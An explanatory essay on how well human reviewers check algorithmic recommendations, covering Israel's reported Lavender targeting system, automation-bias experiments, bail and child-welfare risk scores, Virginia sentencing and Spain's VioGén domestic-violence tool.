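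Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. They knew that the armed groups have no women in their fighting ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. The value of this check depends on how many of the wrongly listed people are women. If half were women, the check would cut the share of wrong names from 10% to about 5%, but if one in ten were, the share would fall only to about 9%. Checking for a man couldn't rule out a male police officer or civil defence worker whose communications resembled a militant's, and the officers said the software had made such mistakes. It also couldn't rule out a man who had been given a militant's old phone.

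To clear such a man, an analyst would have had to look for separate evidence of what he did and check whether he was still the one using the phone. The officers said such checks were normal before the war, when the army planned strikes on people's homes only when the target was a senior commander.

The Israeli army denies using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and says its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

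The two accounts agree that Lavender exists and that it brings together intelligence about individuals. Both could be partly true. A database that combines sources could also rank the people in it, and officers under pressure could have spent only 20 seconds on an examination that written rules required. But the accounts contradict each other on whether officers treated Lavender's output as a list of targets.

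Outsiders cannot currently settle this. The Guardian's article draws on the same six interviews, which Abraham shared with the paper, so it doesn't independently confirm what the interviewees said. The army has not released the test behind the 10%, and it isn't clear who did the checking or what counted as belonging to an armed group. Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people, but nobody outside the army knows how many of them the army attacked or how many strikes relied on the system. A log of the time officers spent on each name and a new check of a random sample would answer much of this, but only the army could provide them.

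Even a reliable error rate for Lavender would not account for many of the deaths. According to the officers, the army often struck marked men at home at night. They also said that in the first weeks of the war it accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for a single junior militant. If that is true, a strike on a correctly flagged man could also kill relatives who had not been flagged.

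## Experiments on people who review machine recommendations

Michigan's figures could not show whether staff made fraud findings more accurate, because staff and software may have handled different cases. Experimenters avoid this problem by giving everyone the same cases and choosing at random who sees a machine's recommendation. They also know the right answers, so they can count the mistakes a reviewer lets through. The main weakness is a lack of realism, since most participants are volunteers at a computer and no one is harmed if they judge a case badly.

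### The standard design

Participants judge a set of cases, some with a machine's advice and some without. Researchers often write the advice themselves and label it "AI", which lets them choose which pieces of advice are wrong.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer follows it** | Correct decision | Wrong advice followed |
| **Reviewer rejects it** | Right advice rejected | Correct decision |

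Psychologists attribute errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, to automation bias. The tendency to reject right advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion, can do just as much damage. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose combat system correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner in 1988. The crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

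Whether a reviewer improves on the machine depends on both errors. Let p be the share of the machine's answers that are right, w the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer rejects, and r the share of its right answers that he rejects. For a yes-or-no decision:

final accuracy = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × w

Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer rejects 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. In 100 cases, the reviewer corrects six mistakes and introduces nine, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. To keep accuracy at 90%, the reviewer would have to be nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. An agency might still want the review if the nine new mistakes only let overpaid claimants keep their money, while the six corrections each save an innocent person's benefit.

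The choice of denominator matters as much here as it did for credit files. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first on their own and then after seeing the software's estimate. The researchers counted a case of automation bias when the participant's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% cut-off but the software's estimate and the participant's second estimate were both on the wrong side. They divided these cases by all the assessments made with the software's help, including those where the software was right. If the software is wrong about 10 images in 100, and a pathologist who would have judged all 10 correctly follows it on five, her automation bias is 5% by this method, although she followed half of the wrong advice.

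When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far people move towards the advice:

reliance = distance moved / (distance moved + distance still left to the advice)

If the pathologist first estimates 20%, the software estimates 60% and she settles on 30%, her reliance is 10 / (10 + 30), or 0.25. This measures how much she followed the software, not whether doing so was wise.

Most of these experiments leave out errors of omission, where a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. Kahn and colleagues, for example, let participants reconsider an answer only when advice appeared.

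### From pretrial risk scores to company reports

Harvard computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran some of the best-known early experiments on public decisions. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they asked online workers to predict whether defendants would miss their court date or commit another crime if released before trial. Some participants also saw a risk score. These participants predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they were poor at judging the accuracy of their own predictions.

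A much larger trial used a duller task with clear answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a proposed figure, and marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating the kinds of mistakes language models make. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite the trial in the International AI Safety Report and add that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

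Participants judged about two-thirds of the proposed figures correctly. This is a modest result, because four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so marking every figure as incorrect would have scored 57%. How many errors participants caught depended heavily on the kind of error.

| Error in the proposed figure | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented number | 82% |
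| Right number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

Participants caught most of the errors they could see by comparing the figure with the table, but missed most of those that required them to apply a rule. The proposed figure for another table was correct, but recognizing that took some knowledge of how companies account for electricity, and only 21% accepted it. A caseworker may have the same trouble. He will probably notice two swapped digits in Joan Mercer's wages, but he would have needed to know the benefit rules to see what was wrong with Robodebt's averages. The careful reviewer in the million-claimant example cleared 80% of wrong flags, but participants in this trial did that well only on the easiest kind of error.

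Nor did they slow down when something was wrong. They spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones.

Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to click "incorrect". The extra work made people reject fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Beck and colleagues emphasise the missed errors, though overall accuracy was slightly higher with the extra work, at 68% against 66%. That difference disappeared once they adjusted for other factors. Many agencies make staff write a justification for every override. If caseworkers respond as these participants did, this requirement will make them accept more wrong flags, whatever its effect on average accuracy.

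About 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who liked AI more missed more of its errors, while the sceptics were more accurate overall despite rejecting more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics might explain their results. Starting with three wrong figures instead of three correct ones made no meaningful difference to how people treated the rest.

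### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers assigned right and wrong recommendations at random and based the main comparison on the easier aircraft, which participants could check against a guide.

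| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Judgments in the AI comparison | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The gap between cadets and the public in following wrong advice seems real, though the percentages understate how often it happened because they are calculated from judgments that include many where the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated the chance of following it at 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

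The last row is less reliable. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. They say they compared only cases where the advice contradicted a person's first answer, but the totals suggest that they included other cases too. Each cadet judged five easy aircraft, and about four in nine of those judgments should have come with AI advice. That makes about 524 judgments with advice, close to the 516 in the table. Only about half of them can have involved right advice, so if the cadets really rejected right advice 229 times, they rejected nearly 90% of it. More plausibly, many had already given the right answer and were counted as rejecting the advice because they kept their answer.

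Military training may not explain the difference either. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI far more familiar. The public also did barely better than chance when practicing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage persisted after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but those scores came from only five aircraft per person.

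Both groups changed their answers almost as often for a human analyst as for an AI. Among cadets, the rates were 6.1% for the analyst and 6.5% for the AI. Some automation bias may therefore be a willingness to take advice from anyone who seems knowledgeable. An experiment without a human adviser for comparison can't distinguish this from a specific tendency to defer to machines.

### Monitors who miss the largest errors

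People often justify human review on the grounds that a machine can handle ordinary cases as long as someone steps in when it makes a terrible mistake. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this with 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students. The participants predicted how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100, using nine facts about each pupil, such as family background, favourite subject and hoped-for occupation.

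Before each block of five pupils, participants chose whether to take recommendations from a statistical model or another person. The instructions correctly stated that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, and the other could adjust it.

| | Could not adjust | Could adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model over the person | 66% | 73% |
| Average error of the final prediction | 17.4 points | 18.0 points |
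| Average confidence in their predictions (0–100) | 41 | 48 |

Participants who could intervene felt more confident but did slightly worse than those who could not. They changed 63% of the recommendations, so they were not simply accepting them all. But they changed only 60% of the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 points, compared with 64% of the rest. Their changes to the worst quarter were also smaller, averaging 9.6 points compared with 11.3 for the rest.

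These differences are small, and the monitors intervened in most of the bad cases. More importantly, they were no better at finding large errors than small ones, probably because they had the same nine facts as the model, so an unusual pupil's profile misled both. Sele and Chugunova say their results might not apply to reviewers with more expertise or different information. Giving the monitor the pupil's last maths report, as a school could, would have been a much fairer test of vetting.

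Participants still wanted human monitors. When asked how often a person should stay involved in important decisions made by algorithms, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they answered 75 on average.

### Why people miss rare errors

In most of these experiments, the machine is wrong far more often than a good system would be. The advice was wrong in four of the seven scored cases in the emissions trial and in about half the cases in the aircraft study. Real reviewers may see hundreds of correct outputs before a wrong one, and there is good evidence that people are bad at finding things that rarely appear.

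In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It happens partly because people who seldom find a target give up sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one.

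The target for someone reviewing flags is a wrong flag. The next table applies Wolfe and colleagues' miss rates to 10,000 flags. It is only an illustration, because reading a benefit file differs from scanning a picture.

| Share of flags that are wrong | Wrong flags | Reviewer misses | Wrong flags that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 7% | 350 |
| 1% | 100 | 30% | 30 |

The more accurate system still harms far fewer people. But the reviewer is about four times as likely to miss each wrongly flagged person, so an agency shouldn't assume that a check that worked well with a poor system will work as well with a more accurate one. Studies of automation bias support this. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy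 varied.

Rare errors can't explain every failure of review. Most of HMRC's child benefit flags were wrong, so staff checking them against payroll records would have found many errors. The low-prevalence effect matters more for systems like the Metropolitan Police's live cameras, which gave wrong alerts so rarely that an officer might go months without seeing one.

One countermeasure is to show reviewers errors more often. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback reduced misses. Hiding deliberately wrong cases in the queue, as the EDPS suggests, could have a similar benefit. But reviewers who know the queue contains planted errors may look harder than usual, so the share of planted errors they catch could overstate the share of real errors they would catch without the test.

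### Advice that fits a prejudice

A reviewer could follow advice at a reasonable rate overall but more readily for some groups than for others. Green and Chen found signs of this with the pretrial scores. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants agreed with the score more when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a White defendant as low risk. Software could therefore lead to different treatment even if its errors affected both groups equally.

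In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for the same pattern, which they call selective adherence, in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction from an algorithm or a human expert and had to decide which teacher's contract a school should not renew.

| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the expert? | Followed advice more when it fitted a stereotype? |
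|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

Unlike the other participants, the civil servants did not follow advice selectively, although people often cite this work as evidence that officials do. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect might fade over time. The civil servants may also have guessed what the study was about and answered more carefully than they would at work.

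In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to screen job applicants with the help of a simulated AI. Applicants' names and affinity-group memberships signalled their race. Without the AI, or with one that had no racial preference, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too in up to 90% of cases.

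The 90% figure comes from the strongest condition, not the average, and the participants were members of the public, not professional recruiters. Wilson and colleagues also made the applicants similarly qualified, so participants could follow the recommendation without ignoring a better CV. A recommendation may decide the choice when nothing else distinguishes two people. But real shortlists are often full of similar applicants, so a biased ranking could have a large effect without any recruiter knowingly passing over a stronger candidate.

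People's beliefs about a ranking also matter. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020), participants picked four people from a ranked list of ten for jobs such as moving furniture. The instructions said that an algorithm had analysed each candidate's full résumé, which the participants could not see. Someone who believes this has a sensible reason to defer to the ranking. An employer gives its staff the same reason to defer when it shows them less information than the software used.

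Evidence from working recruiters is scarce. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform: recruiters searching for CVs by hand, AI matching alone, and a combination. The recruiters' own lists were fairer to men and women than the AI's, and more deliberation was associated with fairer results. Kaya works for Jobindex, a Danish job site. The study did not plant biased recommendations, so it can't show how often recruiters would have noticed one. Recruiters who deliberate longer may also differ from hasty ones in other ways that affect fairness.

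### Do people and machines together beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments and compared each combination of people and AI with either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average, the combinations did worse (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

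Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual results, with a small correction for sample size. A value of −0.23 means the combination scored, on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation below the better of the two working alone. If both sets of results follow bell curves of equal width, about 59% of the results from the better one would beat the combination's average.

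The comparison is demanding, and combinations of people and AI did usually beat people working without AI. The results varied widely. Combinations tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. They also lost on decision tasks but did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

This pattern is unsurprising given the formula for final accuracy. To match the machine's accuracy, a reviewer needs to reject wrong answers at 1.5 times the rate of right ones when the machine is right 60% of the time, and at 19 times the rate when it is right 95% of the time. A reviewer who has the same information as the machine but is less accurate will seldom manage that.

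The meta-analysis gives agencies reason to doubt that adding a reviewer with no extra evidence will improve decisions. But it doesn't follow that they should drop the reviewer whenever the software scores better, since a caseworker who has Joan's payslips can probably judge her file better than the software can.

### Crowdworkers and professionals

One objection to much of this research is that the participants had little reason to try. Someone paid a couple of pounds to check emissions tables may accept any plausible number, whereas a judge or doctor has professional and moral reasons to check carefully.

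Payment schemes lend the objection some support. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 experiments in which online workers made decisions with AI. Of the 88 that described how they paid participants, 41 mentioned only a basic payment, such as a flat $2.50, and no bonus, so careless participants earned as much as careful ones. Researchers usually gave no reason for the amounts they chose. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) also points to weak incentives among lay participants, and reports that experts working on familiar tasks tend to show weaker automation bias.

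A bonus does not necessarily help, though. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants an extra £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. The sum may have been too small, or the top 10% may have seemed out of reach. Participants may also have been trying already but found the rules on how companies account for electricity hard, in which case more money would not have helped.

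Radiology shows more clearly what expertise can do. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

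The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong machine suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got most of those cases wrong. The radiologists did this task for a living, although here they knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers.

Agudo and colleagues cite other research, by Green and Chen, that found little difference between laypeople and professionals in justice system decisions. They used it to justify testing members of the public. The gap may depend on whether professionals get good feedback. A radiologist often learns from a biopsy whether she was right, but an official who denies someone release before trial never finds out whether that person would have come to court.

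Professionals don't always have better incentives than volunteers. Crowdworkers have no reason to look hard, but professionals may have two hundred files to get through and a manager who wants them to agree with the software. UnitedHealth employees, for example, reportedly had to stay within 1% of the software's predictions.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but their results are among the least consistent. They are meant to help a caseworker notice when the software has flagged someone for a bad reason. Ziadeh and Knoche examined 37 studies of people using AI to make sense of data and found contradictory results. In some, showing people evidence against the recommendation made them feel better informed and think for longer, while in others it only made the task more tiring. One study found that a summary of the model's training data and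 known weaknesses reduced automation bias, but others found no effect. Differences in the tasks and in users' expertise may explain some of this, but the results don't support any single figure for how much explanations help.

Explanations can also do harm. Beck and colleagues cite research in which misleading explanations made people perform worse even when the AI's suggestion was correct. According to Kahn and colleagues, Romeo and Conti favour designs that get people to verify the output themselves, and warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For a benefit flag, the most useful explanation might be a short list of documents that would prove the flag wrong.

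Warnings about reliability change how much people follow advice, but not necessarily how well they choose. In the aircraft study, some participants read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and others that it was still in testing. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time with the tested adviser and 4.6% with the other, while the label hardly affected the public. The researchers had assigned the labels at random, regardless of whether the advice was right. The cadets responded sensibly to what they knew, but such a warning doesn't help a reviewer tell which recommendations are wrong.

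Some older support for accountability comes from *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told some participants in a simulated flying task that they would have to answer for their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both commission and omission. The result suggests that it matters what people have to answer for. Officials have a reason to check the file if they must explain every wrongly stopped benefit, and a reason not to if they must explain every override.

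Asking people to decide before they see the advice has the best evidence behind it, but it works less well than it first appears. Agudo and colleagues gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases with witness statements and asked whether the probability of guilt was high, medium or low. An "AI" gave the right answer in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. One group judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and the other saw the assessment first. Both groups gave their own verdict while the AI's assessment was off the screen, and at another point chose whether to confirm or change that assessment.

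| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Personal verdict correct, AI wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Both personal verdicts correct, AI right | 35% | 63% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the wrong AI assessment | 43% | 34% |

In the top row, the participants who judged first were much more accurate, but they had not yet seen the wrong advice. Once they saw it, their accuracy dropped to 43%, and their remaining advantage over the other group was small enough to be chance. The middle row shows that people who judged alone also missed the benefit of good advice.

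Of the 150 people, only 25 accepted the wrong assessment outright, 58 gave the correct answer, and 67 chose "medium". An audit that counted only how often people agreed with the machine would have found very little automation bias. But "medium" was still a bad answer for a defendant if all the witness statements pointed to his innocence.

In a second experiment, Agudo and colleagues had 260 people rate guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. When the evidence suggested innocence but the AI suggested guilt, the average rating was 18 among people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment and 28 among those who judged after. The witness statements were deliberately clear this time, so the AI had shifted opinions even in easy cases.

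Other experiments give more support to having people make their own judgment before they see the machine's. In Green and Chen's experiment, people who estimated a defendant's risk both before and after seeing the score predicted more accurately than people who saw the score first or not at all. Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked participants to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants who answered before seeing it did better and followed it less, though some still changed their answers to agree with it. Participants tended to dislike the designs that most reduced their reliance on the AI, so an agency's staff might look for ways around them.

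It is also harder to have reviewers decide before seeing the software's result when they check flagged claims than when they read mammograms. A caseworker who knows that his queue contains only flagged claims knows the result for each one before he opens the first file. To hide the flags, the agency would have to mix in unflagged claims and ask him to judge them all from the evidence. That would add to his workload, but the agency would also learn something about the overpayments its software had missed.

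## Studies of officials who work with risk scores

Volunteers in an experiment often have the same facts as the software, but officials may also have taken the phone call, met the family or worked in the same town for twenty years, which could help them recognise a wrong score. This is difficult to test in a real office, because no agency could ethically give its staff false scores about real children. However, a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave staff there false scores about real children.

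### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

When somebody calls Allegheny County's hotline about possible child abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether a social worker should investigate the family. In August 2016 the county gave its screeners a learned risk score, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Two models use county records, such as welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health data, to estimate the chance that someone will report a child again and the chance that the county will remove the child from the home. The screener sees the highest score, from 1 to 20, for any child in the case. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the tool also labels the case "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

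De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the risk scores that screeners saw with the ones the tool should have shown them. For a time, some of the tool's database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so a parent with several earlier referrals could look like a parent with none. Most scores stayed close to the correct value, but a few were more than 12 points too low.

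| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Cases investigated | Investigations that led the county to open a case |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | almost 60% | more than half |
| Correct or too high | about 30% | 15% |

If the screeners had followed the displayed scores, they would have investigated both groups equally often. They could do better than that without knowing about the fault, because they had heard the call and could look up the family's real history in the county's database, which still held the right figures. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these screeners had learned the job without a score, and ask whether people hired later would do as well. Like the Dutch caseworkers, the screeners saw no reasons for the score, but they had enough other evidence to judge the case.

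Screeners were less good at correcting scores that were too high, and the correction was clear only in the highest band. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled "mandatory" and 57% of those given that label wrongly. The 57% isn't an error rate, because some of these families may have been just below the threshold, or the call itself may have justified a visit. But the pattern would make sense if screeners saw an unnecessary visit as a smaller mistake than leaving a child in danger.

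The county learns much less about the families it doesn't investigate, which is known as the selective labels problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues partly avoid it by using the recalculated score as their benchmark, since it exists for every family, but that score is only the model's estimate. They also check what investigators decided, though those decisions can't show how many of the uninvestigated families needed help. The share of investigations that ended without a new case or a link to an existing one fell from 63% before the tool was introduced to 56% afterward. The screeners seem to have chosen somewhat better, although opening a case is itself a judgment by the agency.

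### Race and the decision to investigate

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied the same office in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and White children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points. With the screeners' judgment it was 9, according to a summary by Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*

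The 20-point gap is for a hypothetical office that follows every score, not for the actual office before it had the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the county's decisions before and after it adopted the tool, and found that it investigated slightly fewer Black children and slightly more White children afterward. The two results are consistent if screeners kept the tool from widening the gap by departing from its scores.

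A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were more accurate. The gap would also shrink if screeners wrongly left Black children in dangerous homes, and selective labels make that hard to rule out.

*Better Together?* (2025), a later field experiment with child-protection workers, reports that access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations among children with low scores. The researchers suggest that the score led workers to compare a low-scoring Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. This is compatible with Cheng's result, because a tool could reduce the gap among low scorers while its highest scores widen the gap overall.

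### Bail judges who overrule the software

Bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, using 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. By law, these judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Software adds up points for factors such as age and earlier convictions, then recommends release or detention. The judges released 54% of the defendants the software recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

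Selective labels are a serious problem because nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The share of judges who do worse than the software ranges from 0% to 98%, depending on whether Angelova and colleagues assume that all the detained defendants would have behaved well or that all would have behaved badly.

They narrow this range with the help of the court's rota, which assigns cases to judges almost at random within a shift. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants. For each judge, Angelova and colleagues calculate:

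effect of overrides = misconduct rate among the people the judge releases − misconduct rate if the software released the same share of people

Using the same share matters because a judge who ranks defendants in the same order as the software, but is stricter, should not count as less accurate.

Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 16% of them commit misconduct. The software would have released the 80% with the lowest scores, but judges detained some of those people, so the misconduct rate for the whole group has to be estimated. Suppose that judges who release 80% of this low-scoring group see a misconduct rate of 13%, and judges who release 90% of it see 13.5%. Extending that trend to 100% gives an estimated rate of 14% if everyone in the group were released. The judge's overrides would then have raised the misconduct rate by two percentage points. In the real data, the trend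 seldom has to be extended far, because some judges release nearly all low scorers.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the software, and an estimated 69% did worse than if they had picked people to release at random. When Angelova and colleagues extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and made no assumption about the people that judge detained, they still found that at least 87% did worse than the software.

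The study's averages suggest how bad some of the judges' choices were. Judges released 83% of defendants, and the misconduct rate among those released was 15.9%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everybody. This implies that only about 9% of the people kept in jail would have committed misconduct if released. That figure is rough, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% estimate changes it by about six points.

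The software's recommendations were not very reliable for individuals either. Judges released some of the high-risk defendants whom the software recommended detaining, and the study's figures imply that about 29% of them went on to commit misconduct. The rate might have been higher among those the judges detained, had they been released. Even so, a tool can rank defendants better than most judges do and still give a weak reason for jailing a particular person.

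### What the better judges did differently

The other 10% of judges beat the software, and their results were not just luck, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. They overrode the software about as often as the weaker judges did, and for defendants with similar recorded risk factors. An agency that monitored only override rates could not have told the two groups apart.

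The difference seems to come from how the judges used information that the software lacked. Judges receive a report that also mentions, for example, homelessness, mental illness or a threat to a victim. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been accused of a serious violent crime. In a survey, they placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges placed more importance on mental health, drug use and money.

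Years on the bench made no measurable difference to judges' performance. The only background that predicted performance was earlier work in law enforcement. Judges who had done such work were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

These judges also worked in conditions that would make vetting difficult for anyone. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes and took place by video. They rarely asked the defendant anything, whereas the Allegheny screeners could ask the caller another question. The results therefore show that a professional with full authority to disagree can make a system less accurate, but not that a judge with more time would do as badly.

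### Leniency in Virginia

Officials may also override a score for reasons that have nothing to do with prediction. In 2002 Virginia introduced a checklist to find the 25% of people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who were least likely to reoffend, so that judges could give them probation or a shorter sentence. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges followed fewer than half of the resulting recommendations.

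The checklist still affected sentences. Defendants who scored just inside the low-risk cut-off were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just outside it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores, so total incarceration for these offences stayed about the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

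Judges often departed from the checklist to spare young defendants. Young people reoffend more, so the checklist gives them more points, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The checklist raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by four percentage points relative to older defendants. It would have raised it by 15 points if judges had always followed it.

A judge can agree that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think prison is the wrong sentence. In the 2024 journal version of their Virginia study, Stevenson and Doleac describe judges' departures from the risk scores as "suggestive of alternative objectives". They calculate that if judges had strictly followed the scores, fewer people would have been incarcerated but young people would have received longer sentences. The study therefore doesn't show that judges ruin good predictions, though critics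 sometimes cite it as proof. In bail decisions, the law gives judges a single aim, so Angelova and colleagues can call an override a mistake with more confidence.

Stevenson and Doleac handle selective labels by counting everyone's new felony convictions in the three years after sentencing, including any time in prison. They compare defendants eligible for the checklist with others, before and after it was introduced. The comparison measures whether the whole policy reduced crime, without guessing what each prisoner would have done if free. It can't show whether a particular override was right.

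Judges could reasonably disagree with the predictions, because even under ideal conditions, the best models that Stevenson and Doleac could build explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

### Spain's VioGén and the women it rates low risk

In the bail and child-welfare systems, a wrong flag can lead to an innocent person being jailed or a social worker visiting a family's home. In Spain's VioGén system, a high score leads to protection, so a false negative can result in a death.

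Police who take a complaint about violence by a partner or former partner answer a set of questions, and the software calculates a risk level. Until 2025 the levels were negligible, low, medium, high and extreme. From 2007 to January 2025 the police made more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the order that sets out the current rules.

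Officers may overrule the software, but officials told the New York Times that officers accept its risk level about 95% of the time, in an investigation carried by The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The auditing organisation Eticas had earlier reached the same figure, but The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that Eticas had only limited data, so the two figures may not be independent.

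A 95% acceptance rate doesn't prove automation bias, because the officer fills in the questionnaire and will often reach the same conclusion as the software. The bail judges' decisions also showed that frequent overrides can do harm. A better test would compare women whose risk level officers raised with similar women whose level they left unchanged, allowing for the extra protection the first group received.

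According to Spain's equality ministry, the Ministerio de Igualdad, a woman at the lowest risk level received the same police measures as anyone else who reports a crime, mainly information about her rights and the help available. Police also had to review her risk every three months and could add protection if she needed it.

Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) recounts the case of Lobna Hemid. In 2022 the software rated her as low risk, the police in Madrid accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband left custody the next day and killed her seven weeks later, before a three-month review would have taken place.

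A low rating can also influence decisions outside the police. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a mother who asked a judge to stop her children's father from seeing them. The judge refused, partly because police had estimated the risk as low, although an estimate of the danger to a woman is weak evidence that her children are safe. Seven months later, in September 2018, the father killed both children.

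### How many cases VioGén misses

About 8% of the women rated negligible risk and 14% of those rated low risk have reported further harm, according to interior ministry figures in The Star's article. These percentages are shares of the women given each rating, whereas a false negative rate would be a share of all the women who were harmed. Both probably understate the harm, since some women don't go back to the police.

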